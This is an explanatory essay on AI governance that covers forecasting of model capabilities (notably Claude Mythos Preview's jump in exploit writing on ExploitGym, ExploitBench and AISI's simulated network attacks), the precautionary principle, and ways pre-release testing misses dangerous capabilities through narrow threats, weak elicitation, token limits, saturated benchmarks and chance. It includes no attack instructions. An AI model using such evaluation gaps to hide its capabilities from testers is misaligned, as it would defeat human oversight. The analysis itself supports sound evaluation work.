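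Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score a developer could hope to reach with a given amount of training compute. For each of six benchmarks, they set this limit at the score that 98% of models with that much compute would not exceed, then checked it against models released later. On four benchmarks, 96% to 100% of the later models stayed within the limit. In mathematics the limit kept rising because newer models got more from the same compute. These checks covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so they did not test forecasts for larger models. Zhang and colleagues also warned that a new type of training method could raise the attainable scores.

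Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict the best models' performance directly. They tested six methods on past models, and the typical errors ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. They then forecast scores for January 2026 on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They expected 55% from models with basic tools and 66% from models whose users had worked harder to improve their performance.

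In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the challenges it was given, in all ten trials. This is an imperfect test of the forecast, since it came three months later and left out five challenges. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored gains from letting models compute for longer. Even so, a government planning around the forecast of 66% would have been badly unprepared.

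It is especially hard to forecast a larger model's performance when the small models all score zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026) describes a way around this. Researchers give the small models hints, measure how performance varies with computing power and the amount of help, and then calculate how a larger model would do without hints. This method beat the ordinary forecast in some of the comparisons. Like every other method here, it requires a test of the capability in question, so it can only help with dangers that someone has already identified.

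### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

The best-documented recent surprise is Claude Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software, called a vulnerability, to do something the software's owner has forbidden. An attacker usually needs to find a vulnerability and then build an exploit for it.

Carlini and colleagues wrote of the model's cyber skills, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attributed them to general improvements in writing code, reasoning, and working without supervision. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In one experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced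 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark of exploit writing was difficult enough to measure it. Two suitable ones appeared over the following weeks, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 vulnerabilities, since fixed, in widely used open-source programs, a browser engine and the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, a model receives a description of the flaw and has two hours to use it to run unauthorised code and retrieve a hidden string. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if successes through other flaws are included. The testers had switched off some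 of the defences that protect real systems.

The other benchmark, ExploitBench, divides exploit writing into 16 abilities, so it also measures partial progress. Mythos Preview gained full control of the browser engine with 21 of 41 flaws. No other model did this even once in the same set-up. Several could trigger a flaw, and a few could make progress inside the protective "sandbox", but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. Cheng and colleagues called this step a "capability cliff".

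Anthropic ran these tests on its own models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides more independent evidence. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attempt a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

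| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym tasks solved, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| Full control on ExploitBench, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| AISI's simulated attack, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI's simulated attack, completed attempts | 0 | 3 of 10 |

The last two rows come from the same simulation and resemble the thirty-step example. Average progress rose by 38%, from 16 steps to 22, while the share of attacks completed rose from zero to three in ten.

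AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulation had no active defenders, lacked common security software, and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The testers also gave the model access to the network at the start. However, the result may understate what the model could do, because it was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit.

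### How much of this was a surprise

AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the same tasks take human experts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of how quickly this length was doubling went from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were outliers or the start of a faster trend. The estimates are rough, partly because only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

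Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Seven months is quite a long time for an organisation that needs to fix its software before attackers get similar models.

Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a leap in discovering vulnerabilities. Reports of serious flaws rose sharply after companies began using the model, but those companies had also begun spending far more to find them, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

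The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie had raised a similar doubt in April, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They complained that Anthropic had shown the model's successes without revealing how often it reported flaws that weren't there, and noted that a security company had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. This is a fair objection to the claims about finding flaws, but the later ExploitGym and ExploitBench results make it much less persuasive against the claims about exploiting them.

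Other evidence points to a continuing trend that accelerated. On a benchmark of simulated attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money), the amount Anthropic's models could steal had been doubling every 1.1 months. For models since late 2025, it has doubled every 0.7 months. On Anthropic's measure of general ability, progress leading up to Mythos Preview was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress, depending on where the comparison starts. The company attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, but it withheld the details and acknowledged large error bars.

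So informed observers could have predicted that models would soon become much better at cyberattacks, and some did. They would probably have got the date wrong by several months, and they had little basis for predicting that this particular model would learn to turn flaws into complete attacks. If a research advance caused the improvement, a regulator who knew only the size of the training run could have missed it.

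### What this does to the argument for withholding

The argument for withholding dangerous technology depends on people being able to choose what they build. Unpredictability weakens that argument, because nobody can decline to build a capability they don't know they are building. For example, Anthropic decided to make a model that was better at code, reasoning and independent work, and the resulting model could also break into browsers, though Anthropic had made no separate decision to build that capability.

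Even with a perfect forecast, the company might not have been able to remove that one skill. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the same improvements made the model better at both exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. In a case like this, the developer can only choose whether to build the whole model, and not building it means giving up much that is useful.

Unpredictability can also support a stricter rule. A developer who cannot predict what a training run will produce can still decide not to start it. A regulator could therefore control access to inputs, such as very large amounts of computing power, without predicting any particular danger. The harder it is to tell safe projects from dangerous ones beforehand, the stronger the case for regulating the whole class.

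Restricting a technology by its inputs only works if those inputs are related to the danger. Evidence from Zhang and colleagues suggests that compute predicts many known abilities fairly well for a while, but less well where training methods are improving quickly. A broad restriction must also bind every developer who could do the same thing, which is still difficult when the capability is unforeseen.

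One objection to precautionary control is that benefits are unforeseen too. Anthropic did not specifically train Mythos Preview to protect software, yet by June 2026 the company's first 50 or so partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners might have found some of these with older models and the same budget, so the number may overstate how many discoveries a ban would have prevented. But a ban that stopped the training run would have stopped the model's use for defense as well as for attacks, and nobody could have listed the lost benefits beforehand.

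Suppose one model in a hundred would cause a disaster, the other 99 would each do an equal amount of good, and nobody can tell which is which. Using the broad gate to refuse all hundred is worthwhile only if the disaster would be more than 99 times as bad as one ordinary model is good. A catastrophe that kills millions may be that bad, but a wave of ordinary cybercrime probably would not be. If tests could identify the bad model after training, a regulator could refuse only that one and keep nearly all the benefit.

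Unpredictability leaves both the good and the bad outcomes of a technology uncertain, so it does not by itself favour refusing approval. These outcomes need not be equally likely or equally large. Supporters of a broad approval requirement need a further reason to think that the worst outcomes outweigh the lost benefits, perhaps because the harm could not be undone.

### Which kind of surprise it is

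Forecasting failed to predict Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, but tests revealed it before release, so Anthropic could still limit access to the model. For surprises like this, a review that can block release preserves most of the control that the argument for withholding needs, without stopping every large training run. The case for an earlier review then depends on the risks while the model is inside the company, such as theft of the weights or an accident during internal use.

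A detection failure is more damaging to the argument, because willingness to refuse a dangerous model does not help once the model has passed its tests. In AISI's first tests, an early version of Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, on a network with industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not prove the model was bad at such attacks. The stronger version that Anthropic's partners received completed that attack in three of ten attempts, and the original 32-step attack in six of ten. Anyone who relied only on the first tests would have underestimated the released model.

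The case for a broad restriction on inputs is strongest when tests fail to detect a capability, because the restriction doesn't rely on those tests. But it helps only if it stays in place, or at least limits what developers can build. If regulators lift it as soon as a model passes the same tests, it offers no protection against what they miss.

A model can improve after its release without any further training. Pimpale and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With simple tools, it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while the best public system built around it solved 62%. An accurate test with the simple tools would therefore have been a poor guide to what people could later do with the model.

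Refusing to build the model would also have prevented this, but it would have meant giving up everything else the model could do. After release, a developer keeps some power of refusal only if it has withheld the weights.

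## When precaution is a sound rule for choosing

A regulator who cannot estimate the odds of a technology's good and bad outcomes still has to decide whether to allow it. The best-known rule for such cases is the precautionary principle, often summed up as "better safe than sorry", which grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. It has more than twenty published definitions, and a regulator could approve a product under one but have to ban it under another.

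### Weak and strong versions

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment that governments adopted in 1992. Under it, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" when the possible damage is "serious or irreversible". This weak form removes one excuse for inaction but leaves governments to decide which measures to take.

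The strong form of precaution moves the burden of proof. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and declared that the people who propose a risky activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". Their version covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, not only serious ones, and leaves out costs. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes a stricter version that the president of Friends of the Earth put to the US Congress. It would forbid a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

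Sunstein also borrows a finer scale from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The right-hand column below adds an example for AI.

| Version | Rule | Example for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | A government may act before anyone has proved a model dangerous |
| Margin of safety | Stay below the level at which harm appears | Restrict models slightly weaker than those that do badly in safety tests |
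| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards, unless the developer shows there is no appreciable risk | Require the best known protection against theft and misuse |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity, unless the developer shows there is no appreciable risk | Block release until the developer has made its case |

The effect of a burden of proof depends on how much proof is required. Nobody can show that a new drug will never hurt anyone, so drug agencies ask for trials of a certain size and quality. AI developers have a harder problem, because they cannot prove the absence of a capability that nobody has thought of. Taken literally, the Friends of the Earth version would therefore ban every frontier model permanently. A workable version has to specify what evidence is enough, such as passing a particular set of tests.

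According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the strong form does not demand certainty, though critics often assume it does. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends it as a way to make firms research the dangers of their products before harm occurs. If a product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, a firm may prefer not to look for dangers. This is a good argument for AI, because the developer has the model and the staff and computing power to test it.

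Some lawyers think governments already have a duty to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle in international law applies to AI as well as the environment. But lawyers have long disagreed about whether the principle binds every state, and even a duty to follow the weak form would leave governments free to choose very mild measures.

### Harm, evidence and response

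The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts under most of these formulations in 2002: a harm, a level of evidence, and a response. Two rules for AI show how much depends on filling them in:

- If a model could conceivably help someone kill thousands of people, nobody may train it.
- If tests show that a model gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon, its developer may not publish the weights.

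Both rules are precautionary, since neither waits for an attack. But the first bans the model if an attack is merely possible, while the second requires test results and restricts only how the developer releases the model. Someone could easily accept the second rule and think the first absurd.

Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify legal controls.

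### How the strong form can forbid everything

Sunstein accepts the weak form, which he considers close to a truism. He objects to a strong form that requires regulation of any possible risk to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Regulation also creates possible risks. A ban on genetically modified crops, for instance, might deprive very poor people of cheap food, so the strong form forbids the ban as well as the crops. Sunstein wrote in an article for the Cato Institute that the principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

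AI presents the same difficulty, since withholding Claude Mythos Preview from everyone would have denied it to defenders as well as attackers. Sunstein thinks people miss the conflict because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to believe that nature is benign.

Defenders reply that most versions apply only to serious threats, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, finds these replies incomplete because the contradiction returns if the precaution itself might do serious harm. He also rejects the argument that regulators can put protection first because doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Passing a regulation is an action, so if it causes harm, the government has done that harm.

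Steel's own solution is to require that a precaution be proportionate, which he breaks down into two tests:

- **Consistency:** the version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass, regulators should prefer the less costly.

The rule about conceivable mass killing fails the consistency test because a ban on training could also conceivably kill thousands, perhaps by denying scientists a model they need to develop a vaccine. Manson made the general point that if mere possibility is enough, someone can always imagine a way for the precaution itself to end in catastrophe.

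A rule that requires actual evidence does better. AISI's simulated attacks gave some evidence that Mythos Preview would help criminals if it were available to everyone. There was no comparable evidence that limiting it to about 50 partners for a few months would cause a disaster. So the rule can support staged access (release to a few vetted users first) without also counting against it. If staged access would protect people as well as a complete ban, staged access is the more efficient choice because it has fewer drawbacks.

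The consistency test also reveals a problem in newer work on the moral status of AI. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes institutional safeguards for systems that pursue goals on their own, model themselves and respond to norms, because people can't rule out that such systems matter morally. But people also can't rule out that safeguards for an AI system would make a dangerous one harder to shut down. The paper adds that doing nothing must carry more risk than the safeguards would. That condition is sensible, but meeting it takes evidence about both risks beyond the fact that they can't be ruled out.

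### Peterson's theorems

Peterson (2006) proved two theorems in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* and argued that they show no version of the principle is a reasonable rule for decisions that may end in a fatal outcome.

One theorem concerns a rule under which the chooser must prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, and must treat two options as equally good if they are equally likely to do so. Suppose there are two plans for releasing a model, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. Plan A has a 60% chance of a small benefit and a 39% chance of a large one. Plan B has a 39% chance of the small benefit and a 60% chance of the large one. Plan B is better, but the rule treats the plans as equally good.

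The natural fix is to let benefits break ties. But then even the smallest reduction in the chance of catastrophe would outweigh any benefit, so a government would have to give up a cure for cancer to lower a one-in-a-million risk by a billionth. Peterson's other theorem covers versions without the clause about ties, but it also assumes, roughly, that a large enough chance of something good can make up for a small enough chance of something fatal.

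Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that these assumptions don't fit the cases the principle is meant for, in which officials often cannot list the outcomes or compare their value. Neither he nor Peterson changed his position. Rush Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since proved similar results under much weaker assumptions, which allow for outcomes that nobody can compare in likelihood or in value. Appealing to deep uncertainty is therefore not enough to defend a rule of this kind.

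The theorems are a problem for anyone who ranks options by the chance of catastrophe before considering anything else. They are a much smaller problem for Steel's approach, which considers the drawbacks of a precaution, or for a rule that applies only in special circumstances. Peterson himself has defended precaution in another role, as a guide to what officials should believe. He thinks they should aim for beliefs that are likely to protect health, even if this means more false alarms.

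### Choosing the best worst case

Philosophers often make precaution exact with a rule called maximin, short for "maximise the minimum". The chooser finds the worst outcome of each option, then picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

$$\text{choose the option } a \text{ that maximises } \min_s u(a,s)$$

Here $u(a,s)$ is the value of option $a$ if the world turns out to be in state $s$. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave an example in 2006. With option A, you either receive $100 or are shot. With option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B looks like the sensible choice.

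Maximin is a poor rule in general. It prefers an option worth 7 or 6 to an option worth 15 or 5, giving up a possible gain of eight to avoid a possible loss of one. Gardiner therefore limited it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from John Rawls's work on justice:

1. Nobody has reliable odds for the outcomes.
2. The choosers care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
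3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Under these conditions the rule avoids paralysis, but critics find it trivial, because people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they can do so while giving up almost nothing. Steel adds that several other decision rules give the same answer in such easy cases, so these cases don't show what regulators should do when precaution means giving up a lot. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) looks at how people take precautions in navigation and concludes that no single rule underlies them.

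Sunstein has come to defend a limited use of maximin. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) still calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but allows that it may make sense when nobody can assign probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) turns Gardiner's conditions into two questions of degree, asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often give rough answers to both without knowing the odds. For example, if a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million, maximin would require banning it, but a sensible regulator would ignore maximin.

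Economists have objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin, since it gives up any gain to avoid any chance of something worse. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes people know the chances. The objection still has some force when people know that a disaster is very unlikely, even if they can't say exactly how unlikely.

### Gardiner's conditions applied to unknown capabilities

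A technology with unforeseen capabilities easily meets the condition that **nobody has reliable odds**. Experts disagree enormously about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and there is no record of past cases to settle the matter. But regulators may know something about the odds, and then they don't need maximin. Let $p$ be the chance that a model causes a disaster, $L$ the loss if it does, and $B$ the benefit if it doesn't. On an ordinary comparison of expected values, refusal is worthwhile if

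$$pL > (1-p)B$$

Suppose everyone agrees that the probability of disaster, $p$, is between 1% and 5%. Refusal is right throughout that range if the disaster would be more than 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, and approval is right throughout if it would be less than 19 times as bad. The regulator needs a better estimate of $p$ only when the ratio is between 19 and 99.

Caution can be reasonable even when the odds are known. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes pessimism about unknown odds from giving bad outcomes extra weight whatever their odds, and argues that the second is the better foundation for precaution. In one simple version of this approach, the chooser squares the probability of the better outcome. At $p = 1\%$, the 99% chance of safety then counts as about 98%, which roughly doubles the weight on disaster. Refusal becomes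 worthwhile once the disaster is about 49 times as bad as the benefit is good, rather than 99 times as bad without the extra weight.

The most disputed question is whether people **care little about the gains**. Gardiner argued that the world could afford to stabilise greenhouse gas emissions. A defender of precaution can argue similarly that refusing the next AI model leaves people with the models they already have, which most would find acceptable. Sunstein replies that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Some of those gains might prevent other catastrophes, and it is hard to say that people care little about that.

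Whether precaution is a sound rule also depends on the precaution. In the invented figures below, "regret" is how much less an option delivers than the best option would have delivered in the same circumstances.

| Option | Value if the model is dangerous | Value if it is safe | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | −100 | 20 | −100 | 100 |
| Staged access | −10 | 12 | −10 | 10 |
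| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Maximin favours withholding the model. Minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, favours staged access because it counts the lost benefits. If the benefits of a safe model were fifteen times as large, minimax regret would favour releasing the model to everyone, but maximin would still favour withholding it. Gardiner's conditions reduce this problem by restricting when maximin applies. If people could live with a loss of 10, staged access would have no unacceptable outcome, and they would have no reason to use maximin to rule it out.

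The condition that **the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes** is plausible for some models, such as one that could help someone start a pandemic. It is much less plausible for a model whose worst likely effect is more fraud. Maximin also requires the chosen option to be better in this respect. In Steel's account, Gardiner's conditions require the precaution to be sure to avert the catastrophe. One company cannot ensure this by withholding its model if nine others may release theirs. This requirement therefore fits a rule that binds every capable developer much better than restraint by one company or country.

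A threat is easiest to establish as credible when someone has identified the danger and tested for it. The evidence for dangers nobody has identified is that earlier models of the same kind have surprised their makers. This shows that more surprises are likely, but not that any of them will be catastrophic.

It is easy to be overconfident about whether a technology meets these conditions. Gardiner thought one could reasonably argue that genetically modified crops met them. Sunstein observes that this example now looks badly out of date.

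### When nobody can list the outcomes

Maximin doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a list of possible outcomes. If nobody has imagined the worst result of releasing a model, it won't be on the list. The same is true of the worst result of withholding the model. When both worst cases are unknown, a regulator cannot use maximin to choose between release and withholding.

This problem is less serious than it looks, because an unknown capability can do a familiar kind of harm. Before Mythos Preview, few people could have said when a model would learn to turn browser flaws into complete attacks. But criminals had been shutting down hospital computers for years, so people already knew what such attacks could lead to. Stewart doubts that the precautionary principle has any interesting use without some description of the outcomes, but he allows the description to be vague and provisional.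 "An attack that disables hospitals across a country" is precise enough to compare with the loss of a useful model.

Sometimes nobody has thought of the harm in advance, as with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Maximin is no help in such cases, so a regulator needs a different reason to prefer caution. The best reason is that a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall published weights. Waiting may also turn ignorance into uncertainty, and uncertainty into measurable risk. Sunstein accepts this as a reason for delay but points out that delay can also cause deaths. This argument relies on the value of keeping options open, as Collingridge's did, rather than on the worst case.

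### Rules for each use, and the innovation principle

Some critics think precaution is the wrong starting point for AI. Bronwyn Howell makes this case in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. She argues that regulators designed their precautionary frameworks for an older kind of AI, which finds patterns in large data sets. She considers these frameworks a poor fit for language models and prefers rules for specific applications.

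There are good reasons to regulate each use separately. A drug agency knows which disease a pill is for, who will take it and at what dose. A language model might help with both homework and contracts, and no single review can weigh the risks and benefits of everything people might do with it. But a medical regulator can compare a model's diagnoses with those of doctors, and a financial regulator can check its lending decisions for discrimination. If a rule for one use turns out to be too strict, people lose only that use. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, similarly objects to treating AI technologies as guilty until proven innocent and wants regulators to judge them by their outcomes.

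Rules for particular uses work well when a known organisation uses a model for a known purpose and can correct its mistakes. They do little to stop a criminal from downloading a model and using it to attack a power company, because criminals don't seek a regulator's approval. They also don't cover an accident inside the developer's laboratory. The last chance to prevent such harms may come before the developer releases the model, or even before it uses the model internally. That is an argument for a check that developers must pass before those steps, aimed at a few very severe harms, with rules for particular uses covering the rest.

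European industry groups have promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013 as a counterweight to precaution. Under the mild reading, governments must fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. This reading is compatible with the Rio Declaration, which already limits precaution to cost-effective measures. Both principles then require officials to estimate $p$, $L$ and $B$ and compare the two sides of the inequality above. Under the stronger reading, governments must allow an innovation until someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. This contradicts the strong form of precaution, because the two put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

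The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* gives examples of how regulators can partly ease the tension between precaution and innovation. For AI, a popular compromise is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under supervision, for a limited time and with a limited number of users. The limits reduce $L$ while the regulator learns more about $p$ and $B$. A sandbox suits a medical chatbot that only two hospitals may use better than it suits a general-purpose model, which people could use in so many ways that the regulator may learn little from a small trial about what would happen after release.

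## What testing before release can miss

Approval before release relies on tests, and a test can miss a capability that the model has. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a dangerous capability when one is present. Testers can rarely measure sensitivity for frontier models, because they would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous.

A developer testing a new model before release first chooses a threat, such as the model breaking into a hospital's network and shutting down the network. The developer then builds tasks that stand in for the attack. Testers try to get the model's best performance on those tasks, score the results, compare the score with a threshold and decide what to do. A mistake at any of these steps can let a model pass even though it could carry out the attack.

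### Choosing the threat and building the tasks

Testers look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. If the developer worries about locked computers but not altered prescriptions, no test will involve altering a prescription. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that people can use general-purpose models in too many ways for testers to anticipate every failure before release.

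Once testers have chosen a threat, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, they need a safe substitute for it. In computer security the usual substitute is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercise may leave out something that matters. For example, a hospital may run old medical software that the exercise doesn't include, and the model may happen to be good at attacking that software.

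A task can also require an irrelevant skill that the model is bad at. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that about a fifth of benchmarks require answers in a particular format that some models have difficulty producing. A model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong may receive no credit.

In that review, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. These were academic benchmarks published up to 2024, so the private tests that governments and developers use now may be better, though they are harder for outsiders to check.

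### Getting the model's best performance

Testers use the term "elicitation" for trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. They can give the model software tools, write clearer instructions, let it try again after a mistake, or let it work for longer. A model that fails a test with poor elicitation may pass with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

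How long the model may work is the easiest part of elicitation to measure. Testers usually limit how many tokens it can read and write in each attempt, which keeps tests cheap and comparable. The limit did little harm when models soon got stuck anyway. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers typically allowed.

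McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether the same was true outside computer security. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI more inference compute on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
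| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, so solving one more adds about 8 points, and the gain varied widely between models. The gains in software may be small only because the usual limits were already high. In medicine, though, a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference, so testers can't assume that a larger budget would raise every low score substantially.

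The limits matter most in hacking. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at results from 71 hacking tasks, on which all ten models were still improving when they reached a limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a score still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on what the model can do. It estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, and with 50 million, tasks that take about 14 hours. The Decoder reports a similar result from Lyptus Research, whose estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the limit rose from 2 million tokens to 10 million.

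Tests with a fixed token limit miss the most serious abilities first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. With fewer than 30 million tokens, none of the models AISI tested could complete its 20-hour simulated attack on a company.

Attackers can let a model use more tokens than testers allow. In AISI's tests in early 2026, an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which is cheap for a criminal who hopes to extort money from a hospital. Testers spend more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each.

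### Scores, thresholds and decisions

Testers may get the model's best work and then score it wrongly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair. Automatic checks rejected working solutions to many of the tasks that models often failed. The same mistake in a test of dangerous capabilities would make a model look safer than it is.

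A benchmark can also become too easy. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models. They compared the top five models' scores on 60 benchmarks and found high saturation on 29, including very high saturation on 14. Their index depends on how close together the scores are, so it can also be high when all the models do equally badly. Benchmarks with private questions did not seem less saturated, but there were only four of them, too few to settle the matter.

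High scores on a hacking test show that models can hack, but a saturated test cannot show how much better a new model is than the last one. If the regulator's threshold lies beyond the hardest task, a model can cross it without any change in its score. AISI's set of short hacking tasks, none of which would take a person more than 12 hours, is now saturated because the best models nearly always complete the longest ones. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate the length of task that models can complete. The limit makes models comparable, but it also understates what they can do.

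A threshold can give false reassurance. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, the token budget would determine which side of it the model fell on. Testers may also compare the wrong version of a model with the threshold. This could have happened with Mythos Preview, because a later version did better than the one AISI tested first.

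Finally, test results have to be interpreted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially when testers had limited access or resources. It also says there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a financial incentive to treat an unclear result as a pass.

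### What a clean result is worth

Even if the testers make none of these mistakes, they may be unlucky. Suppose a model can complete an attack in one attempt out of 50, so that its success rate $p$ is 2%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails in all of $n$ attempts is

$$P(\text{no successes}) = (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, testers who made 50 attempts would have about a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of seeing no successes. But an attacker who made 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success, and would spend about $1,000 at AISI's average cost.

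One can also ask which success rates remain plausible after 50 failures. The usual answer is the largest $p$ that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.058$$

If a model fails a task in all 50 trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that it succeeds less than about 6% of the time. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the "rule of three", which puts it at roughly $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a success. Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has not yet caused any complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a well-known 1983 article in which Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no such events does not mean there is no risk.

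| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 50 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 36% | 149 |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.95% | about 300,000 |

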